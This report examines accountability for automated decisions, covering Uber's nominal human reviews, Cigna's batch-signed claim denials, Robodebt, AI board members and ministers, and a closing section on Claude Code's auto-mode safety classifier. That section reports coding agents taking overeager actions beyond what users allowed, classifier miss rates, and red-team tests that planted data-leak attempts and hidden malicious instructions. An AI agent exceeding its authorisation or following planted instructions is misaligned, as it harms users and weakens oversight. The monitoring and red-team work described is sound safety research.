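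Some refund requests and code changes suit an AI agent, and others are better left to a person. An agent can approve a refund for a parcel that the courier has marked as lost, but a customer's claim that a faulty heater damaged the carpet needs someone who can ask questions and weigh the answers. A code change that automated tests cover fully is easier to leave to an agent than one that alters who can see customers' data. A company that sorts approvals only by amount would give a $200 carpet claim to the agent and a routine $20,000 invoice to a person, when the reverse would often be better.

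## What algorithmic management shows about automated decisions

Employers were using software to make decisions about people long before anyone proposed naming an AI agent as an approver. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, discipline or dismiss workers, first drew attention at companies that organise work through an app and has since spread to banks, call centres and transport firms. The software is rarely recorded as the decision-maker. When software closes a driver's account, the driver gets a message from the company, and when it rejects a patient's insurance claim, the patient may get a letter signed by a doctor. Most of these systems are much simpler than a modern AI agent, but they are the largest source of field evidence on what happens when software makes decisions that are recorded under someone else's name or no name at all.

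### How often software manages people

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, used a survey to compare employers in six of its member countries. Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked mid-level managers at 6,047 firms, all in workplaces with at least 20 people, about 15 uses of software, from setting shifts to tracking how tired workers are. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) published the results in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. The figures below come from the OECD's summary of the survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, and from Stan (2026), *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*.

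| Share of firms using software to | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any of the 15 tasks | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruct workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

Stan attributes the difference in sanctions to the law. The OECD is more cautious in its summary, and mentions the attitudes of firms and workers as well as regulation.

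The OECD counts any tool that partly automates a manager's task, and even tools that only collect data about workers, so the 67% figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of American firms let software punish people. One firm's software might cut a bonus automatically, while another's suggests a warning that a manager then writes and signs. The survey is therefore good evidence of how many firms have such tools, but it offers little evidence of who has real authority over the result.

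Most managers who used the tools liked them, and 60% said their decisions had improved. But nearly two-thirds had noticed at least one problem. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, which 28% reported, while 27% could not follow the software's reasoning. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard. The safeguards they could choose from included guidelines, audits, complaint channels and an ethics officer, but not a named person who answers for a particular tool's decisions. A firm could therefore have several safeguards and still leave its managers unsure who is responsible for a mistake.

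Surveys of workers produce lower figures. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses a 2024 survey in which 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that one allocated their tasks, and 10% that one set their working hours. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that 24% had their working time allocated automatically in another survey, of more than 70,000 workers, published by the European Commission (2025). The second figure for working time is more than twice the first, although both surveys covered the whole EU. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) complains of this kind of inconsistency.

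Workers also can't report software they don't know about. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* describes a union survey in which 34% of respondents, mostly in technology and telecommunications, did not know whether their employer used such tools. Worker surveys probably miss many cases in which an employer has hidden the automation.

A European Commission poll from October 2026 seems more reassuring. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of small and medium-sized companies used AI or algorithmic management. People made the decisions in 90% of companies, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. Almost half of the companies did not trust these systems with decisions about staff.

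However, these are companies' own descriptions of who decides, and companies have a reason to keep a human name on unpopular decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports a poll in which 78% of Europeans took a negative view of firing workers automatically. An insurer whose doctors signed every denial in a second or two could truthfully count itself among the 90%.

### Uber's two reviewers

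In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' software had used their data. The GDPR entitled them to an explanation of the logic behind a decision only if the decision was solely automated. The companies therefore had an interest in showing that people had been involved in the decisions.

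One of the Uber cases concerned four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out Uber's account of the process. Software called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Uber said that its operational risk team in Kraków investigated cases manually, and that two members of the team made the final decision, following internal protocols.

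A lower court had accepted this account. The appeal court rejected it, finding that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of the drivers' barrister. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the company had no personal contact with the drivers. Such contact matters because the driver may be the only person who can explain a suspicious pattern of trips.

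The court applied the same label to other decisions, including how the platforms assigned rides, calculated prices and rated drivers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ola had already lost on some of these points in 2021, when a lower court found that its drivers were subject to automated decisions in a case that also dealt with wage penalties, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). On appeal, both companies had to disclose the data behind the "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles" they kept on drivers. The judges rejected the argument that this would expose trade secrets, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. Despite that title, the rulings did not decide whether the drivers were employees.

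The drivers won an explanation, which is less than getting their accounts back. According to their union, ADCU, Uber had to tell them which factors had counted in the decision and roughly how much, so that they could challenge it. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had still not done this for two of the drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records penalties of €584,000, with another €4,000 for each further day of delay. Uber still maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions. Figures on how often those teams had overruled the software would have strengthened its case.

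### Cigna's batch signatures

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, handled this step. Cigna's PXDX system compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and sent claims that didn't match to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

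Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. One doctor denied 121,000. At that speed, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours, whereas five minutes per claim would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for those two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. When reporters asked whether its doctors could reject claims without examining them, Cigna said the description was "incorrect" but repeatedly declined to give details. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so a denial affected who paid, not whether the patient received care.

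Cigna's explanation about faster payment is hard to reconcile with one of its own presentations. In 2014 the company was paying claims for a certain nerve test without reviewing them. It added the test to the PXDX list after estimating that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, defended it by saying that having doctors review each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and that Cigna would have to hire many more of them. A careful review can cost more than a claim worth a few hundred dollars, which is a reason to change the rule that a doctor must review every denial, or to simply pay small claims. It doesn't justify telling patients, through a doctor's signature, that a doctor had judged their case.

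Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. One patient who appealed was a doctor. Cigna had denied his claim for a $350 vitamin D test as medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

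One successful appeal doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong, and neither do appeal figures. If 5% of 300,000 patients appealed, 285,000 denials would stand without anyone having looked at the file. Some of those patients would have accepted a correct decision, and others would have decided that $350 wasn't worth months of letters. A company that uses appeals to measure the accuracy of its AI approver will likewise count unchallenged errors as correct decisions, especially where each decision involves a small sum.

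Two Cigna members have sued the company in California, where insurers must investigate claims thoroughly and fairly. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna used PXDX technology to avoid reviewing claims individually. Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify codes on claims.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme largely removed people from the decision, so it did not have Cigna's problem of a misleading signature. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used software to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare payments. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The software divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported.

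Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging the earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The software would wrongly treat those 13 reports as false and calculate a debt. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

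A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. According to a summary of the Royal Commission, income averaging as the department used it neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law.

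The commission held people responsible rather than the software. The department developed the proposal, and Scott Morrison, then social services minister, put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. Officials had identified a need for new legislation while developing the policy, but the scheme went ahead without it. The commission found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about this. He rejects the finding. The commission also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner's office, which were supposed to act as checks on the department. In a sealed chapter, it recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

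These findings came too late for most of the people affected. A tribunal had struck down income averaging in numerous individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out, but each successful appeal corrected only one debt, and the scheme continued for everyone else. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

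Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, read the report's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human would have helped if they could ask for payslips and cancel any debt the payslips did not support. A clerk ordered to accept the averaged income would have produced the same false debts. BTW Media likewise argues that the decisive fault came before the software, in the assumption that an annual total could prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. Automation still made the error easier to repeat, because clerks could hardly have issued 20,000 notices a week by hand, and some of them might have objected.

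### If the software had been the named approver

Some of the harm in these cases came from the automation, or from the rule behind it, and would have remained even if everyone had known that software made the decision. The rest came from making it look as though a person had decided.

If Uber had recorded ERAF as the decision-maker, it would have conceded from the beginning that the drivers could demand an explanation and a real human review, which would have saved them a long legal fight. Instead, they first had to prove that the review they had supposedly received was symbolic. The penalties came in October 2023, more than two and a half years after the lower court's ruling in March 2021. But labeling the decisions correctly would not have made the fraud rules more accurate. A driver whom the software wrongly flagged would still have lost income until someone corrected the mistake.

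The label would probably have mattered most at Cigna. In states that require a medical review, Cigna would have been admitting a possible violation if its letters had said that PXDX had denied the claim and that no doctor had opened the file. It would have had to abandon the system, pay for real reviews or persuade legislators to change the law. More patients might also have appealed, since people are presumably more willing to question a list than a doctor. Some of the blame would have shifted from the doctors whose names were on the letters to the executives who decided what went on the list. Those doctors were somewhat like the people in a moral crumple zone, although they were freer to refuse than a pilot in a falling plane.

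Naming the software would have changed very little about Robodebt, because the public already knew that the debts came from a computer, which is how the scheme got its nickname. People did not know that officials had identified a legal problem before the scheme began. If an accountable owner had been required to certify in writing that the method was lawful, much as officials in Finland must approve an automated process, officials might have had to deal with the problem earlier. Yet Robodebt already had a minister and a department head who were clearly responsible for it on paper, and for four years nobody with the power to stop the scheme did so. This is a problem for the argument that naming an owner makes responsibility clearer.

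People also gain little from knowing that software makes decisions if they can't find out how. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed workers in British telecoms and finance call centres. About 81% faced constant voice recording, typically with software that rates the emotional tone of each call. Union representatives said these ratings could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. Workers reported unexplained drops in their scores and feared losing points for their accent. They were less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it.

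Correction by a manager differs from the reviews at Uber and Cigna because the manager acts on a complaint, hears information the software did not have, and can change the result. It also takes far less time than signing every decision, because workers don't challenge most scores. But it depends on workers being willing to complain, and someone on a temporary contract may prefer to accept a low score.

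In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) propose giving all EU workers enforceable rights to independent human review. They want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to include these rights because the Platform Work Directive covers only workers who get their jobs through an app. They would also keep employers responsible for software they buy from vendors and require them to suspend harmful systems. Their proposed right to know which systems are in use would make hidden automation harder, and the duty to suspend could stop a system that is harmful even though everyone knows about it. They note that software can comply with every privacy rule and still set unreasonable targets.

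### Limits of the field evidence

Nobody knows how common nominal approval is. The Uber case became famous because drivers sued, Cigna because former employees talked to reporters, and Robodebt because a new government set up an inquiry. A fraud team that regularly overrules its software gives nobody a reason to sue, so it is unlikely to appear in court records. The surveys can't show how common nominal approval is either, because they record whether a person makes the decision but not how long that person spends on it.

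The field evidence also lacks a fair comparison with human decisions. The appeal court in Amsterdam decided what Uber had to disclose, not how often ERAF was wrong. Human investigators working alone might have accused more innocent drivers or fewer. Eurofound found more job strain and poorer well-being among employees whose performance was monitored by software. This could be because monitoring is stressful, or because employers with tight targets and high staff turnover are more likely to buy the software.

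The answers above about what would have changed are informed guesses, because none of these organizations made the same kind of decision under two different names. Cigna, for example, did not send half its denials in a doctor's name and half in the software's, so we cannot tell from its records whether a different name would have led more patients to appeal or made its executives more careful.

This evidence is also limited because it comes from older systems. PXDX and Robodebt applied fixed rules, while a modern AI agent could read the patient's file or ask the welfare recipient for a payslip. Its mistakes would be different and perhaps rarer. But organizations would still have much the same reasons to approve decisions without properly reviewing them, because a real review would still cost far more than a signature.

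Companies could run the missing comparison themselves. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez conducted a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturers, using a simulated management system that the researchers could alter. Aloisi and De Stefano report that consulting the workers preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. An insurer or retailer could use real decisions instead. At a random half of its branches, letters refusing a refund would name the AI agent and its accountable owner, while managers would keep signing the letters at the rest. An independent reviewer would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals from both groups without knowing whose name had been on each letter. Counting appeals would not be enough, since customers might appeal more often simply because a letter disclosed the AI agent's role.

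## AI systems given board seats and official titles

Uber and Cigna credited people with decisions that software had largely made. A few organizations have done roughly the opposite by giving an AI system a board seat or an official title and telling the public that it helps to decide, although people may still make every decision.

The best-documented case is SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), a member of the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The fund controls the national railway, the electricity grid operator and many of the country's largest oil, gas and uranium companies. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev puts its assets at $96 billion (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). The government is the only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board.

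### SKAI's first months on the board

On 25 September 2025, Kazakhstan's government removed one of the president's aides from the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. That left six people on the board, according to KASE's stock exchange notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). The next day, the government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as a digital independent board member "with voting rights". Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". SKAI analyses board decisions going back to 2008. It uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM and runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies.

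SKAI took part in its first board meeting that October. According to the official account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers had reached 721 billion tenge (about $1.3 billion) in nine months, up 75% on a year earlier. Managers usually present figures like these for directors to question, but SKAI presented them as a member of the board.

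According to the official account, the fund had signed 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The figure of 414 is probably a mistake, because the fund is unlikely to have had fewer contracts than producers. The press office, rather than SKAI, may have made the mistake.

The account does not mention SKAI voting, and there seems to be no public record of how it has voted. Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, *Board of Directors and its Committees*, lists SKAI as a member that attended six of the seven meetings held after its election. A note attributes members' absences to "objective reasons", which does not explain why SKAI missed a meeting. The report describes the board's use of AI more modestly than the announcement did, as processing information, analysing data and preparing recommendations. An AI could do all of this without a board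 seat, which it would need only to vote.

### What one vote can change

The board decides by simple majority. When SKAI joined, the board had six human members, so SKAI's vote could change the outcome only if they split three to three. Such splits are presumably rare on a board that the government chooses and the prime minister chairs.

SKAI could have much more influence through its analysis than through its vote, and an AI doesn't need a board seat to analyze proposals or support decisions. If the directors read SKAI's two-page summary instead of a 300-page proposal to buy a power company, and the summary leaves out a lawsuit, all six humans may vote the wrong way. Samruk-Kazyna wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years as it extends its AI agents to the companies it owns.

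Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told the news agency Fergana that people would write SKAI's prompts and that the public would never learn their wording. The fund develops SKAI, and the board is supposed to supervise the fund's managers. If those managers can change a director's instructions, the director is not independent of them.

The fund initially notified the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, according to Ospanov (2025) in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*. A later sustainability report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, lists SKAI simply as a member and counts four independent directors, all of them human. Only independent directors can sit on the audit committee, so SKAI has no part in the board's closest scrutiny of the accounts.

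It is also unclear what the government elected. Samruk-Kazyna uses the name SKAI for a family of AI assistants that work on personnel, industrial safety and other matters. The fund could presumably replace the model behind its board member without another election, even though a different model might vote differently.

### The natural-person rule and the absentee ballot

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies is as strict about directors as Delaware's. Under Article 54(1), "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". When an association of minority shareholders raised this with the fund, the fund cited a separate law that governs it. Under Article 8(1) of that law, the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder.

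Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, points out that this rule establishes who elects the directors, not who is eligible. The joint-stock law also remains in force unless the fund's law provides otherwise, and the fund's law has no rule on eligibility. If the fund were right, the government might also be able to elect a company to the board, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law doesn't allow. The fund's reply is also hard to reconcile with its sustainability report, where it says its criteria for choosing directors follow the joint-stock law.

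Ospanov has the better argument, but the rule may be difficult to enforce. Only two kinds of people can challenge a board decision in court: a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, and a shareholder, if the decision harms the shareholder or the company. The fund has only one shareholder, the government that elected SKAI, and its directors owe their seats to the same government, so they have little reason to sue.

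Absentee votes, in which directors send in ballots instead of meeting, raise a more practical problem. The decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time, and the law forbids directors to delegate their work to anyone else. Ospanov asks whether another person would sign SKAI's ballot, and whether the board would leave SKAI out when counting the quorum.

These questions must already have come up. The board held 21 meetings in 2025, but only five were in person. Since SKAI took part in six, at least one of the six was an absentee vote. Somebody presumably submitted SKAI's ballot, and the annual report does not identify who. If an employee could reword the prompt until SKAI gave the answer the managers wanted, instead of just copying SKAI's answer onto the form, that employee had more power over the vote than SKAI did. A log of every prompt and answer would show whether this happened.

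The board approves large bond issues and acquisitions, so a successful challenge to one of its decisions could be expensive for outsiders. Ospanov advises investors to seek a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part. The fund could remove this risk by making SKAI an adviser without a vote, and would lose very little.

### Who faced consequences at the fund

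On 11 November 2026, Kazakh authorities detained Zhakupov on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. The government appointed a new chief executive on 1 December. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors at a meeting that day. He also complained that 57% of the fund's non-competitive purchasing was between its own companies, under rules that the fund wrote and enforced itself.

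SKAI reported on procurement at its first meeting, but neither Smolina nor Kemelova connects it with the scandal. Nobody outside the fund can tell whether SKAI ever warned the directors about a purchase, so the scandal is not evidence that an AI director missed corruption. The consequences fall on the fund's human managers, whose performance the government must assess by 31 March 2027 and whose pay and bonuses Tokayev wants to depend on results. SKAI apparently still had its seat in May 2026, when KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) put the board at "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

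### Earlier titles and an observer

Fergana names the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures as the first company to put an AI system on its board. In May 2014 the firm gave an algorithm called VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences) a vote on investments. Since software was not a legal person, the vote presumably counted only if the human members chose to respect it. VITAL's job was narrower than SKAI's. It was also easier to check, because an investment eventually makes or loses money.

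In October 2016, the Finnish IT company Tieto appointed an AI system called Alicia T. to the leadership team of its new data division. The rules on who can be a director do not apply to a division's management team, so Tieto was free to include an AI system. It was also free to ignore Alicia T., unless it had bound itself not to.

Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC) chose a more modest title in 2024, when it made Aiden Insight, a system developed by the technology company G42, a non-voting observer on its board. Aiden follows the directors' discussion, identifies its main themes, and offers data and recommendations as they talk. A later version runs on IHC's own computers and can analyse all the company's investments.

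Aiden may have as much real authority as SKAI, since both can shape what the directors know. But Aiden's title makes clear that the human directors decide. IHC also avoids the questions about ballots and quorums that Samruk-Kazyna has to answer.

NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, made an AI system called Tang Yu a rotating chief executive. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) discusses Tang Yu among earlier AI chief executives and concludes that they fell short. The title does not establish whether Tang Yu could sign a contract, dismiss an employee or release a payment without a human's approval, even though a chief executive usually has much more power than a single director. If it could do none of these, it had less authority than the invoice agent with a $10,000 limit.

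### Albania's AI minister

Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister in September 2025 to fight corruption in public procurement. The national information society agency originally built Diella as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

A year later, that agency was itself under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays the work of a network of investigative journalists, adds in its headline that the investigation concerns cooperation with a criminal group. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) had already accused the government of using Diella to hide embezzlement. Prime Minister Edi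 Rama defended the project at the United Nations on 25 September 2026, saying that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

An investigation of the agency weakens the idea that an AI official removes corruption because nobody can bribe it, although it does not show that Diella approved a rigged contract, or any contract. Corrupt officials who want a particular company to win a contract for 100 ambulances can write a specification that only its vehicles meet. An honest AI judge would then correctly give that company the contract, and the officials could say that a minister who cannot take bribes had chosen the winner.

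Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania’s AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the country's decisions. For a tender, the answer would depend on who writes the specification, who supplies Diella's data and who can change its instructions. If the same agency did all three, adding an AI minister would not separate any duties. Investigators can still question the agency's staff, and voters can still remove Rama, but neither group can effectively hold Diella accountable.

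### Skyfall's AI chief executive

Skyfall AI, a startup whose founders previously sold an AI company to Microsoft, has bought businesses for its AI to run. In July 2026, it originally planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and try to double revenue within six months. PYMNTS reports that humans would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up banking and filing taxes. In *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026), the founders say they first tested their AI on the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon.

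By November, Skyfall had bought three businesses and put a system called Steve-001 in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that monthly revenue at one business had grown by 127.7%, while revenue at another was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it.

These percentages are weak evidence of how well Steve manages. A business that earned $2,000 a month would need only another $2,554 a month to grow by 127.7%. Revenue can also rise because the owner spends heavily on advertising, even if the business loses money. And a new human owner might have done just as well, since people often buy a small business because they see an easy way to improve it. A fairer test would be to buy more businesses of a similar kind and randomly assign half of them to human managers, giving every manager the same budget.

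In its press release, Skyfall AI calls Steve the world's first AI chief executive, though Tang Yu had a similar title earlier. The company says Steve runs its three businesses "autonomously", but also that a human owner still sets the direction and makes business-critical decisions. That sounds like a larger human role than in the July plan. Steve would then be an agent that approves decisions within limits under an accountable owner, and the size of those limits would matter more than the title. The owner would still be running the business if they had to approve every price change, but would have handed over most of the daily work if they decided only whether to sell it.

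Skyfall owns the businesses, so it will probably bear the losses if Steve makes a bad decision. That gives it a reason to supervise Steve closely. It would have less reason to do so if it sold the system to customers who bore the losses themselves.

### Who controlled each system

The organizations have not published full details of these arrangements. The table entries marked "probably" are inferences from who owned or deployed the system.

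| System | Announced role | Who chose its inputs | Who could overrule it | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKAI | Voting board member | The fund | A majority of the board | The human directors and managers |
| VITAL | Vote on investments | Probably the firm | Probably its human board members | Probably the firm and its board |
| Alicia T. | Place in a division's leadership | Probably Tieto | Probably Tieto's managers | Probably Tieto's managers |
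| Aiden Insight | Board observer, no vote | Probably IHC and G42 | The directors | The directors |
| Tang Yu | Rotating chief executive | Probably NetDragon | Probably NetDragon's board | Probably NetDragon's board |
| Diella | Minister for public procurement | Probably the state agency that built it | Probably the prime minister | The prime minister and officials |
| Steve-001 | Chief executive of three businesses | Probably Skyfall | The human owner | Skyfall |

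In every case, people or companies answer for the result. The titles have not created an AI official whom anyone could hold to account, and they can make it harder to see which person to question. The risk is greatest with SKAI and Diella, because the public has an interest in how they are used but cannot see their instructions. A customer of one of Skyfall's businesses can at least complain to the owner or buy elsewhere.

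### What organizations' own accounts can show

Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from the organizations that appointed them. Their accounts are good evidence of the appointments and the powers they announced. They are also fairly reliable when they include unflattering details. Skyfall had no obvious reason to invent a business whose revenue had fallen, and Samruk-Kazyna had no obvious reason to understate SKAI's role in its annual report.

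The known cases are weak evidence that an AI system changed a decision. Samruk-Kazyna's attendance table shows that SKAI took part in six meetings, but a director can attend meetings without affecting any decisions. Organizations also have little reason to publicise an AI officer they have stopped using, so the known cases probably make such appointments look more successful than they are.

Press coverage does not always provide independent confirmation. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI "gets a vote", which is what the fund had announced. The fund's own report of the first meeting, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025), shares much of its wording with the government's, so reading both adds almost nothing. IT specialists told Fergana that SKAI was a publicity stunt, but they had not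 seen it at work, and one of them thought that a system with well-organised data could be useful.

Self-assessment has similar limits. The fund's directors rated their board's performance positively in a 2025 survey. By the end of 2026, the president, whose government appoints them, was complaining about ineffective boards. But he had a reason to blame others for the fund's problems, so his criticism does not settle how good the board was.

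Samruk-Kazyna could provide much better evidence without revealing commercial secrets. Before each discussion, the corporate secretary could record SKAI's recommendation and how each human director intended to vote. An outside auditor could then count how often SKAI's recommendation differed from the managers' proposal, how often directors changed their minds after reading its analysis, and how often someone altered its prompt. If the recommendation never differed, the auditor could test whether SKAI would ever vote no by giving it deliberately bad proposals.

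## AI approvals in everyday company work

Most AI systems that approve work have no board seat or formal title. For example, a coding agent asks to run a command, a second AI system approves it, and the command runs moments later. AI companies have published error rates for this kind of approval, but there seem to be almost no public error rates for AI approvals of invoices, expenses and refunds.

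### Coding agents' commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file on their computer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and people who see too many of them stop paying close attention. Anthropic therefore introduced auto mode, in which an AI classifier allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

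The classifier reviews only riskier actions, such as running most commands or fetching a web page. Claude Code can read files and edit the project it is working on without approval, because reading changes nothing and a developer can check the edits later. The classifier's quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

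Anthropic removes an agent's explanations before a classifier judges its action, so they can't influence the approval. A company could do something similar with invoices by giving the approving agent the amount, the order and the bank details, but not the supplier's covering letter, though this would also exclude some honest explanations.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

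| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage saves users a lot of annoyance but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and the rate also depends on which cases the testers choose. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of over-privileged actions in constructed scenarios.

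In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but hasn't clearly permitted it to overwrite the code's shared history. A finance director who tells an agent to "sort out the supplier's invoice" likewise leaves it unclear whether the agent may accept a new bank account.

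### Comparing the classifier with people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command and could approve or reject it. The researchers compared the testers' answers with the classifier's.

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
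| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have helped very little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed.

Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and a developer protecting a live customer database would probably do better. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment nevertheless supports the argument that a routine human click adds little to an AI approval.

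Users seem to consider larger questions more carefully. They reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Some of the rejected plans must have been safe but not what the user wanted. Even so, a company may get more from an hour of a manager's time if the manager uses it to approve the agent's rules rather than 300 individual actions.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent safer work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

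Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own AI reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without a reviewer, so most of that difference can't be due to the classifier. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon after the test.

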